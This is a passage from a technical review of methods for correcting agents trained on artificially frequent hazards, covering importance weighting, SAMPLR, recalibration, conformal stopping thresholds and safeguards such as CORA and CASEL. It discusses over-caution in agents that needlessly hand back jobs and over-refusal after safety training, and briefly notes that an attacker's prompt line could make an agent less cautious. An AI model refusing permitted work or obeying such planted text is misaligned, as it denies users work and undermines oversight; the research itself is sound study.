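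The algorithm sets the training rate automatically. The rate starts at one half and moves towards the share of a situation's value that comes from rare events, within limits that keep it away from 0 and 1. Suppose a one-step task normally earns 1 point but loses 100 if a hazard strikes, which happens 0.1% of the time. In absolute value, hazards contribute 0.1 points on average and normal outcomes contribute 0.999, so the training rate should be about 9%.

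If a hazard instead earns nothing, as in the longer job above, this rule sets the training rate as low as possible. This works for estimating the value, because hazard-free runs with a weight of 0.999 per step give the exact answer. But an agent that met so few hazards would hardly learn how to respond to one, so the best rate for estimating values may be a poor one for teaching the agent what to do in danger.

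Frank and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, if the agent stores a separate value for each situation, its estimates converge to the correct values for the natural rate. If the agent instead estimates values from a weighted sum of features, its estimates converge to those that ordinary learning would reach at the natural rate.

They first tested the method on small random environments with ten normal situations and one rare one, which occurred with probability 0.001 and carried a very large reward. For each step of their method, they gave ordinary learning 2,300 steps, enough for a 90% chance of seeing a rare event in each batch. Their method still had lower error, and it did about as well as an earlier algorithm that requires every transition probability. In the telecommunications simulation, it estimated the value of a fixed policy within 2,000 episodes, while ordinary learning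 took much longer to reach the same estimate.

The method gave no such advantage when the agent also had to learn the policy. In a 2009 thesis, Frank had an agent design a network for ten cities, and the agent learned about as fast with ordinary training as with the adaptive failure rate. It began by building far more links than it needed, so a failed link rarely interrupted traffic. Whether a hazard matters depends on the policy, so a training failure rate that suits a finished agent may not suit one that is still learning.

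Like the classifier's formula, weighting requires the developer to know the true deployment rate, which for the maintenance agent is the hazard rate. Frank expected that this rate would be difficult to learn from data in practice, and an error in it compounds over the steps of a job. If the developer believes that the rate is 1% when it is 0.1%, weighted training gives a 50-step job a value of 0.61 instead of 0.95. The agent then hands back any job of more than 68 steps, when it should accept jobs of up to 692.

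The other assumption is that hazards don't depend on the agent's actions. This is reasonable for a cable failure or a gust of wind, but deleting a folder without checking it creates the danger. Importance weights can still handle this, but the developer needs to know how risky each action is in each situation, both in training and in the real world. An error in the estimate for one action can change which action looks best.

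### The mix of situations

Weighting a transition corrects what the agent learns about the consequences of a situation, but not how often that situation comes up in training. That frequency doesn't matter if the agent stores a separate value for each situation, but a network with limited capacity will still fit common training situations better than rare ones.

Suppose hazards end the job, and a simple network must use the same rule about checking at every step of a 200-step job. A check loses 1 point in the first half and gains 2 in the second, when the agent is restarting services. In real use, the second half accounts for 47.5% of steps, so always checking gains an average of 0.43 points per step. In training, it accounts for 0.6% of steps, so always checking loses an average of 0.98 points per step. The network therefore learns not to check, even if the transition weights make each gain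 and loss correct.

To restore the mix, Frank and colleagues multiply each update by the weights of all the steps before it, which again introduces a product with high variance. They suggest dropping this product when normal and rare situations have separate features, so that fitting one kind doesn't affect the other. Dropping it would not help with late steps that are missing because hazards ended the job. In their network, operation resumes after a failure roughly where it left off, so the mix of normal situations probably changed little.

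### Weighting policy updates

Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, apply the full trajectory weight to policy gradients, which are updates that make well-rewarded actions more likely. Their developer controls environment variables, such as the wind in a helicopter simulator, that nobody can control in real use. If *u<sub>t</sub>* measures how much better than expected things went after the action at step *t*, each trajectory contributes

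$$w(\tau)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\nabla\log\mu(a_t\mid s_t)\,u_t$$

where the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely. The weight corrects both what follows each situation and how often the situation arises.

Between policy updates, OFFER adjusts the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of these gradients. This lets it find which rare conditions matter, whereas Frank and colleagues had to specify them in advance. The policy provably converges to a local optimum under certain conditions, including that the simulator gives every outcome a nonzero probability. Poorly chosen settings slow learning but don't change the result.

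The main test of OFFER modified a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes the landscape shifted, which changed when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and all penalties became 1,000 times larger. OFFER learned to sample the rare landscape about 80% of the time when the agent could see which landscape it was in, and about 90% of the time when it could not. It did much better than ordinary policy gradients in both cases. When the agent could not tell the landscapes apart, OFFER also soon caught up on normal episodes, because what it learned in one landscape partly carried over to the other. In a third test, OFFER taught a robot arm to avoid a wall that was only occasionally within reach, which ordinary training failed to do.

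Sampling the rare landscape 90% of the time fits the rule of sampling an event in proportion to its contribution, since that landscape would account for 91% of the expected total if penalties were otherwise equal. By the formula above, this leaves an effective share of only 10%, but most of what the agent needed to learn was in the rare landscape.

In the car experiments with two landscapes, the simulator decided once per episode whether the rare condition applied, so the weight had a single factor. Those results are good evidence for weighting a danger that is fixed from the start, but they don't show that OFFER would work when a hazard can arise at any of 200 steps. Its weights would then be the long products in the table, although OFFER might learn to choose a milder training rate.

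### Weights for situations instead of histories

Many different histories can lead to the same situation. If only the situation matters for what happens next, the developer can replace each history's weight with the average weight of all the histories that end there. This average is the visitation ratio, which says how much more often the agent reaches the situation in real use than in training. It can be calculated one step at a time:

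$$w_{t+1}(s')=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w_t(s)\,\rho(s,a,s')\;\big|\;s_{t+1}=s'\big]$$

Here ρ is the weight of a single transition. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) developed a version for estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy collected. Both policies act in the same environment, so ρ in that paper is the ratio of their action probabilities. To correct for enrichment, a developer would use the ratio of the hazard rates instead.

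They illustrate the benefit with situations arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise, and the other moves anticlockwise with the same probability. The variance of the trajectory weights grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the policies favour different actions at every step. But both policies visit every situation equally often, so every visitation ratio is 1 and the developer needs only the weight for the current action.

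The ratio is hard to estimate because, in a large environment, the data rarely contain two different transitions into the same situation. Liu and colleagues therefore train a model of the ratio against a second function, which is trained to pick out combinations of situations where the equation fails. If the second function can represent the policy's true values, the largest failure found this way also limits the error in the estimated reward. On a simulated taxi with 2,000 possible states, the method did almost as well as running the new policy directly. It also did better than trajectory weights on pendulum-balancing and traffic-light tasks, and its advantage tended to grow with longer trajectories.

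This version uses a single long-run distribution, which suits a taxi that never stops working but not a job with a beginning and an end. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) instead estimates the distribution separately for each step. It proves that the average squared error grows at most with the cube of the horizon, if the situations are observable and the ratios stay within fixed limits. In a test where the distribution kept changing during a 64-step episode, the error of this method fell steadily as data was added, while the error of the long-run method did not.

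Visitation weights help only to the extent that the effects of past events fade. For the maintenance agent, if each hazard clears up before the next step, the situation reflects only whether a hazard has just occurred, and the effective share is 95% at every step. If hazards persist, a folder that is still safe at step 50 has a visitation ratio of 12.4, which equals its trajectory weight because a folder can stay safe in only one way. The effective share at that step is 8.5%, as before.

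### When part of the situation is hidden

An agent with a memory may act differently in two folders that are both safe now if an alarm went off earlier in one of the jobs. The two histories need different weights, and averaging them would teach the agent the wrong response to alarms. If the memory is detailed, the same memory may almost never occur twice, which leaves nothing to average and makes the visitation ratio equal to the trajectory weight. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that when the situation is the entire history, every estimator's error grows exponentially in at least one environment.

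Occasional full observations can help. Xie and colleagues tested an environment in which the agent could recognise only one situation, which it visited every other step. They multiplied weights only between those visits, and on long tasks their estimates stayed more accurate than those from trajectory weighting. The same method might work for a maintenance job if a periodic complete audit established which folders were live and nothing else in the agent's memory affected the rest of the job.

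Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, studied a simpler compromise, which multiplies only the weights of the most recent steps. They proved that this works when the effects of earlier steps fade, and that the problem is harder than when everything is observable but easier than when the past can matter in any way. The policies they considered choose actions from the current observation alone, so the proof doesn't cover agents with memory.

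For the maintenance agent, keeping the last ten weights would preserve 61% of the data. That would be enough if hazards cleared within ten steps, but it would barely correct the agent's belief if they persist. After 50 uninformative observations, the learned probability of danger would fall from 92% to 87%, when it should be 4.9%. SAMPLR, which Jiang and colleagues designed for problems like the icy road, recomputes what the agent learns from each step instead of relying on products of weights.

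### Token and sequence weights in language models

Developers of language models routinely use importance weights in reinforcement learning, for a different reason. They usually update the model several times on each large batch of responses, so the later updates use responses from a slightly outdated policy. Each token's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

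GRPO applies these weights token by token. Like a transition weight, a token weight corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the policy would have reached the text before it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, also object that each weight rests on a single sample, so it adds noise without correcting the distribution. That seems too strong, since training averages over many responses, but noise can certainly build up over long ones. Their method, GSPO, gives the whole response one weight:

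$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and |*y*| its length in tokens. The root keeps the weight close to 1, so a few tokens cannot dominate it. GSPO also clips the weights, so a response stops driving updates once its probability has moved too far. When used to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, GSPO was more stable than GRPO and reached better results on mathematics and programming with the same computation. *ACLArena* (2026) adopted GSPO for training agents on long tasks, citing the same instability of token weights.

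GSPO may work for reasons other than its weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model using GSPO's clipping, with and without its weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. *VESPO* (2026) points out that taking the root also biases the weight. The bias may be tolerable when the two policies are nearly identical, but it would ruin a correction for enrichment. For example, a 200-step run without hazards should count 53 times as much as a run with one hazard. After taking the 200th root, their weights are 1.052 and 1.031, so the run without hazards counts only about 2% more.

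Token weights have a similar limitation. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one, and that this approximation holds only when the policies are close. The approximation adds up the weights' small deviations from 1 instead of multiplying the weights. For 200 steps without a hazard, adding gives a weight of 11, while multiplying gives 23,400.

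Much of the work in 2026 concerns another small difference between policies, which arises because developers often generate responses with one program and train with another. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that on long responses, both token and sequence weights vary too much to be used unmodified. Developers therefore cap large weights or discard the affected samples, but in the paper's experiments these measures sometimes only delayed a collapse in training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested combinations of the two, since a few extreme tokens can distort an update even when the response as a whole looks normal.

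*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) proposes a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. This limits the variance but adds some bias. Caps are riskier for correcting enrichment, because the largest weights belong to the long, safe runs that training has made too rare. If the developer capped trajectory weights at 5, a 200-step job would appear to be worth less than 0.01 instead of 0.82, even after rescaling the weights to average 1.

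The best correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared importance weights with score centering, another way of correcting the updates. Centering alone worked best when the program generating responses used lower numerical precision. When that program received the latest model only every 64 steps, centering alone fell behind, and adding importance weights helped. Weights seem most useful when the mismatch comes from a change in the policy rather than from numerical noise.

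All these weights correct for a changed policy, not a changed environment. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026), for example, defines the mismatch as a difference between the training program's policy and the one that generates responses. Both policies face the same prompts and tool results, so their probabilities cancel out of the weight. When the two policies are identical, every weight is 1, even if every training task contains a hazard.

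To correct for enrichment, the developer would have to add a separate factor for the environment. When the danger lies in the request, one factor per task is enough, and GRPO could apply it to every attempt at that task. This avoids the product over steps, but weighting a lopsided mix still shrinks the effective sample. The RUBAS training set described earlier had 2,000 harmful cases and 118 benign ones, excluding those labelled sensitive. If one real request in 1,000 were harmful, weighting these 2,118 cases would give an effective sample of about 118.

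## Corrections that recompute the decision

The developer can use the real rates to recompute what each decision leads to, instead of reweighting recorded outcomes. This can happen during training, inside a planner, or when the agent decides whether to continue.

### Redrawing the hidden facts

In SAMPLR, Jiang and colleagues recompute outcomes one step at a time:

1. A curriculum picks a training environment. It can favour hard environments as strongly as the developer likes.
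2. The agent acts there, which produces a trajectory.
3. At each step, the algorithm calculates how probable each set of hidden facts is, given the trajectory so far and the true frequencies. It draws one set from that distribution.
4. A second simulator starts from the same point with the drawn facts in place and plays out the agent's action.
5. The agent learns from the reward and next situation in the second simulator, while the original episode continues.

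Suppose half of the maintenance agent's training folders are live, compared with 1% of real ones, and the agent has seen one reassuring clue that is a third as common in live folders as in safe ones. In training, 25% of folders with this history are live, so deleting one loses 24 points on average at the earlier stakes. In real use, only 0.34% are live, so deleting one gains 0.66 points on average. SAMPLR ignores whether the folder in the current episode is live. It draws a live folder with probability 0.34% and a safe one otherwise, so deletion has the same average gain as in real use, however many live folders the curriculum selected.

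The agent therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,U(\mu\mid\tau)\,\big]$$

where 𝒟 is the enriched distribution of trajectories and *U*(μ | τ) is the expected reward of policy μ after trajectory τ, calculated at the true frequencies. A policy can respond to each trajectory separately, so making a trajectory more common doesn't change the best response to it. It follows that a policy that maximises this objective makes the best decision after every trajectory that training can produce. A network too small to treat trajectories separately would still have to compromise, and the compromise would depend on the enriched mix.

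Jiang and colleagues also prove a stronger result for curricula that select the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. If the agent gets within ε of the best policy on those, its decisions are within ε of the best in every environment that can occur in real use, including the rare ones. Training at natural frequencies guarantees this only on average. The result assumes that training reaches such a policy, which is not guaranteed for a deep network.

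SAMPLR corrects beliefs and values, and so the plans that depend on them, without the long products of weights. It doesn't correct visitation, so if hazards end most training jobs early, the late steps are still missing. It also doesn't make rare losses easier to measure. After the reassuring clue, only about 34 of 10,000 draws would destroy a database, so the estimated value of deleting would be noisy. A developer could reduce the noise by simulating both kinds of folder each time and averaging the two results, weighted by their probabilities.

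The method needs the true frequencies and a simulator that can restart from any chosen point. If the frequencies are unknown, the developer can estimate them from samples, but any error in the estimate directly affects what the agent learns. Restarting is easy in a driving game and harder on a simulated server, because the redrawn facts have to fit everything the agent has already seen. For example, if the agent has read a log entry showing that a program wrote to the folder a minute ago, the second simulator can't use a server where no program wrote to it then.

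### Fruit and black ice

In the first of two experiments, an agent had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit earned a reward in each episode, and the agent could not tell which. The apple was the rewarded fruit 70% of the time and was worth 3 points, while the banana was rewarded the other 30% and was worth 10. Always choosing the apple would earn 2.1 points on average, and always choosing the banana would earn 3.

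The uncorrected curriculum kept changing how often each fruit was right, so the better choice kept changing too, and this agent did worst. An agent trained on randomly drawn rooms saw the right proportions but seldom learned to get through the doors, and its score levelled off at about 1 point. The most successful agent had a curriculum that chose the rooms but kept the banana right 70% of the time, its natural rate, and it learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to that curriculum here, because the hidden fact affects only the final reward. The experiment therefore shows that a shifting frequency can do harm, but it doesn't test the step-by-step redrawing.

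In the second experiment, a simulated car drove round tracks where any tile could have black ice, which the car could not see and on which it could neither brake nor accelerate. The share of icy tiles varied by track and averaged one in 16. The algorithm counted the icy and ice-free tiles the car had crossed and used those counts to resample the ice on the tiles ahead. For example, it would give the next tile a 3.8% chance of being icy after ten tiles without ice, and a 23% chance if five of the ten had been icy.

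Jiang and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, with ten runs of each, and tested them on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives the average scores.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rates | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
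| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On tracks with ice at its natural rate, SAMPLR did no better than a simpler method that sampled ice at its true rate and let the curriculum choose the shape of the track. SAMPLR did better on unusually icy tracks, which the agent had practiced more during training. A developer who cares only about average performance might therefore do as well with the simpler method. SAMPLR is more attractive when rare conditions matter most, as they usually do when a developer adds extra dangerous situations to training.

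The uncorrected agent's low scores probably don't reflect the over-caution that enrichment should cause, because the agent saw too little ice in training. Its curriculum chose tracks where the estimated room for improvement was largest, and those estimates grew with the scores, which were highest on dry tracks. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong frequency in training lowers performance and that redrawing the facts prevents this, but it is not evidence that agents trained on too much danger become too careful or that SAMPLR would correct this. SAMPLR also had an exact formula for the probability of ice and a perfect copy of the simulator, which few developers of agents for real work would have.

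### Replanning with the real hazard rate

Some agents plan with an explicit model of what each action leads to. If the model stores the hazard rate as a separate number, the developer can change it from 5% to 0.1% and rerun the planner. The maintenance agent would then accept jobs of up to 692 steps instead of 13. It would also prefer the 60 small deletions to the single risky command.

If the risk varies with the situation, the classifier's formula can correct the probabilities inside the model, even though a fixed offset fails on the agent's outputs. When the state is fully known, each prediction concerns one step, so subtracting 3.96 from the log-odds of every predicted hazard gives the right probabilities, provided that enrichment raised the odds by the same factor everywhere.

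Recomputing the decision corrects values and plans together. It also corrects beliefs if the agent updates them with the same model. The developer has to know both hazard rates, and the agent has to keep its estimate of danger separate from its preferences, which most language-model agents don't do.

Planners that look only a few steps ahead usually rely on a learned value for everything beyond, so the developer has to relearn that value as well as correct the rate. Suppose the maintenance agent has 50 steps left, and its planner uses the corrected rate for the next five and a value learned at the training rate for the other 45. The planner would value the job at 0.10 when it is worth 0.95, and the agent would still hand the job back.

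The developer can measure the model's errors when they don't come from a known change in the base rate. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds one step to the usual cycle of acting, learning a model and planning. The developer sets aside some observed transitions and uses them to fit a second, much simpler model that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. If events happen 80% of the time when the first model predicts a 60% chance, the second model changes 60% to 80%. The agent then plans with the adjusted probabilities, collects new data and repeats the cycle.

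They tested this on stock control for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The agent forecast demand, simulated five days of orders and placed the first order of the best plan. Recalibration reduced the units lost to waste or empty shelves from 20,506 to 16,793, or by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). The uncalibrated agent had ordered too little. Recalibration raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2% but cut unmet demand from 5.4% to 2.8%. In a simulated running task, the recalibrated agent needed half as many samples as the previous best method.

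Recalibration may also help with pessimistic predictions that an agent never tests. In another experiment, a program chose repeatedly among several options and saw the reward only for the one it chose. On one data set, recalibrating its predictions raised its total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. In the cases that Malik and colleagues examined, the uncalibrated program had underestimated the best option and so did not choose it. Recalibration made little difference on artificial data that already fitted the program's assumptions.

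They also prove that a policy's average value under a calibrated model equals its true average value. This doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a model can be calibrated on average and still be useless for choosing between actions. Suppose the agent has done equal numbers of the earlier deletions with and without checking, at risks of 0.05% and 0.5%. A model that predicted 0.275% for both would be perfectly calibrated, but a planner that used it would predict no benefit from checking. The method also learns from the transitions that the agent experiences, so it gets very little data about a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 steps. If the developer knows the two rates, setting the hazard rate directly is better.

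### A last phase of training at natural frequencies

A simpler plan is to enrich early training and finish at natural frequencies. In the last phase, safe and dangerous situations come up as often as they do in real use, so training pushes beliefs, visitation, values and plans in the right direction together. This plan doesn't depend on the agent's design. The developer doesn't need to know the real rate if the last phase uses tasks from real work, but has to choose a rate for a simulator.

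However, the last phase contains few hazards. At the real hazard rate, 1,000 jobs of 50 steps contain about 50 hazards, compared with 2,500 at the training rate. With so little practice at emergencies, the agent may lose the skills it learned in the enriched phase, as Lipton and colleagues' network did once it stopped meeting catastrophes. The developer could keep some dangerous episodes in the last phase and give them small weights, but this would bring back a mild form of the reweighting problem.

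An agent can also fail in the opposite way: if it always hands a job back, it never gets evidence that it could have finished. With GRPO and eight attempts per task, an agent that carries on 1.4% of the time will do so at least once in only 11% of groups. In the other groups, all eight attempts score 0.5, so GRPO has no difference in score to learn from. The developer may have to force the agent to carry on in some attempts, preferably in a simulator set to the real rate.

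*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers some evidence on forgetting. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, a second simulates its tools, and a third scores the result for safety and helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to free as much space as possible but does not mention that some files are important.

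Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of trajectories for the same task, teaching them to prefer the one with the higher score. The first round of training used safety scores and the second used helpfulness scores. The study then measured

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety after both rounds}-\text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only}-\text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

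A value of 0 means the second round erased the effect of the first, and a value of 1 means it did no damage. The average was 0.84, or 84%, at both training strengths tested, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. When the order was reversed, so that safety training came second, models kept only 11% of their gains in helpfulness at one strength and 4% at the other.

This result is encouraging for a developer who fears that ordinary work will erase safe habits, but the evidence is indirect. The second round of training changed what was rewarded but not how often the models faced danger. Every ToolEmu task comes with a list of possible risks, so the models kept meeting risky situations throughout. The forgetting that such a developer fears comes from long stretches without danger, and the study had none. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to erase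 the habits, and tested only one benchmark, one training method and no frontier models.

The result could even count against this correction, because if safety training is hard to undo, the excessive caution that comes with enrichment may be hard to undo too. Across all the training schemes in the study, models that gained in safety tended to lose in helpfulness, and a model trained on both at once fit the same trade-off. To test the correction directly, researchers could train an agent on enriched tasks, then continue training at natural frequencies while measuring both over-refusal and the handling of rare dangers.

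### Telling the policy the base rate

The developer could also vary the hazard rate between training episodes and give the policy the current rate as an input. The argument of Ortega and colleagues implies that the network should then learn the right belief for each rate, and its values and plans can adapt in the same way. When the policy is deployed, the developer enters 0.1%. If the real rate later turns out to be 0.3%, the developer only has to change the input.

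This design seems untested for rates of danger. Some similar policies take a permitted level of safety cost as an input, but that level represents how much risk the developer will accept, not how often hazards occur. Low rates matter most in use, but they still produce little data about hazards. Suppose the developer draws rates between 0.1% and 5%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, for 10,000 jobs of 50 steps. About 1,800 jobs would have a rate below 0.2%, and they would contain only about 130 hazards, even if every job continued after a hazard. The network would have to learn how to handle hazards mostly from the high-rate jobs and apply that at low rates. Adding the base rate as an input also doesn't correct the visitation problem.

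If nobody knows the real rate, the agent could try to infer it. Fifty steps with no visible hazards are 12 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 5%, so an agent trained on many rates could become less cautious the longer a job went on without one. Jiang and colleagues discuss methods that learn to adapt to an unknown environment in this way, and point out that a biased training distribution would also bias the inferences these methods make. The agent would begin each job by assuming the mix of rates it had seen in training.

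The obvious way to give a language model the rate is to put it in the prompt. Developers would then have to check that the model uses the number as a prior and doesn't just become more or less cautious in general. They would also have to prevent anyone else from supplying the rate, because an attacker could easily make the agent less cautious by writing "hazards are very rare here."

### Thresholds for whole jobs

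The corrections so far change what the agent learns or calculates. A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and add a rule for when it must stop or ask for confirmation. Conformal methods use a sample of real cases to set the rule's score threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. The scores need not be true probabilities. If an inflated base rate raises every score without changing their order, it does no harm, because the threshold rises with them.

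Setting the threshold step by step doesn't work well for agents. A rule that raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps will interrupt 87% of safe 200-step jobs if the steps are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that steps also depend on one another, so better calibration of each step doesn't guarantee calibration over the whole trajectory.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, treat each whole task as a single case. Their robot uses a language model to list and score possible next steps, and asks a person whenever more than one option scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers find the lowest score the correct option received at any step of each calibration task, then choose a value low enough that the correct option stays above it at every step in the desired share of tasks. With 400 calibration scenarios,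 the method reached the chosen success rate and needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the calibration scenarios come from the same distribution as real use.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the idea to agents that search for documents and call tools. They combine the risk scores of the steps, *S<sub>j</sub>*, into one score for the whole run,

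$$S=1-\prod_j(1-S_j)$$

and accept the run if *S* is below a threshold. The threshold is the highest one for which

$$\frac{1+\text{accepted failures}}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

on *n* calibration runs. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs themselves are interchangeable with future ones. In one simulation where the tools became less reliable after calibration, a rule based only on the final answer accepted failures in 10.4% of runs, above the target of 8%. The full method cut this to 0.6%, but it stopped or redirected 68% of all runs, compared with 57%. In a harsher test, it intervened in 85%.

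Under this formula, a developer who wants to keep accepted failures below 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration runs, even if none of them fails. The runs also have to be natural, with dangerous jobs as common as they are in real use. Suppose 1% of real jobs are dangerous, every dangerous job fails if accepted, and the target is 2%. With enough natural calibration jobs, the rule can accept everything. If half of the calibration jobs are dangerous, the rule has to reject at least 96% of the dangerous ones, and it will also interrupt many safe jobs.

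A threshold can't correct the order of the scores. The enriched agent wrongly scores the 60 small deletions as riskier than the single command, so any threshold that allows the deletions will also allow the command. Whole-job thresholds therefore correct only the decision to proceed, not the agent's beliefs, values or plans. They work best when the developer has already corrected the estimated risk of each step.

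In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for phone-operating agents that closely resembles enrichment followed by correction. Because harmful actions are rare, they trained a risk model on a rebalanced mix and gave harmful examples extra weight. They then set its threshold on separate data. The limit on harmful actions applies to each proposed action, so a 1% limit would still allow an average of one harmful action in every two 50-step jobs.

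With the safeguard, the agent handled 80% of 150 harmful tasks correctly, up from 44% without it, but its rate of harmful actions was slightly higher (4.4% against 3.6%). The safeguard intervened needlessly in 19.2% of cases on the harmful tasks and 0.4% on 150 harmless ones. Feng and colleagues report a combined rate of 9.8% for what they call a realistic mixture, which weights the two sets equally. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, the rate of needless interventions would be about 0.4%.

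*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20-step jobs in which a controller could let each action run, check it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. Giving each job a risk budget, and making the controller stricter as the agent used it up, raised the share of jobs with a serious harmful effect from 7.0% to 11.8% for the same amount of computation. Once a job had used up its budget, the controller used its checks on low-risk actions late in the job, where there was little harm to prevent. The simulation assumed how well each kind of check works, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real agents.

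The same study shows how much data a strict guarantee can require. The researchers kept one random step from each of 40,000 simulated jobs so the records would be independent. Even with that many records, their rule could not certify a limit on risk below 1.4%, although the true risk of the actions it allowed was about 0.35%. The rule used a looser inequality than the formula above, and a tighter one would need fewer records.

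*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate stopping threshold for each turn and divides the permitted error among the turns. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) adjusts the threshold while training the policy, which reduced costs by up to 30% on multi-step questions. Joint training would suit the earlier change-detection example, where the agent waited far too long because its belief was corrected but its threshold was not. Neither method was designed for rare dangers.

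Changing the threshold also changes what the agent does, and therefore which situations it encounters. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious, untested policy, neither of which needs retraining. They reweight data from the safe policy by how much more often the untested policy would choose each action, then use the reweighted data to determine how far the agent can move towards the untested policy without exceeding the permitted risk.

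The over-cautious maintenance agent could serve as the safe policy, and a corrected version as the ambitious one. The developer could then relax the agent in stages and collect new data at each stage, without needing to know the real hazard rate. But the developer couldn't use this method to justify deleting a kind of folder that the cautious agent always skips. The method also assumes the environment doesn't react to the change of policy.
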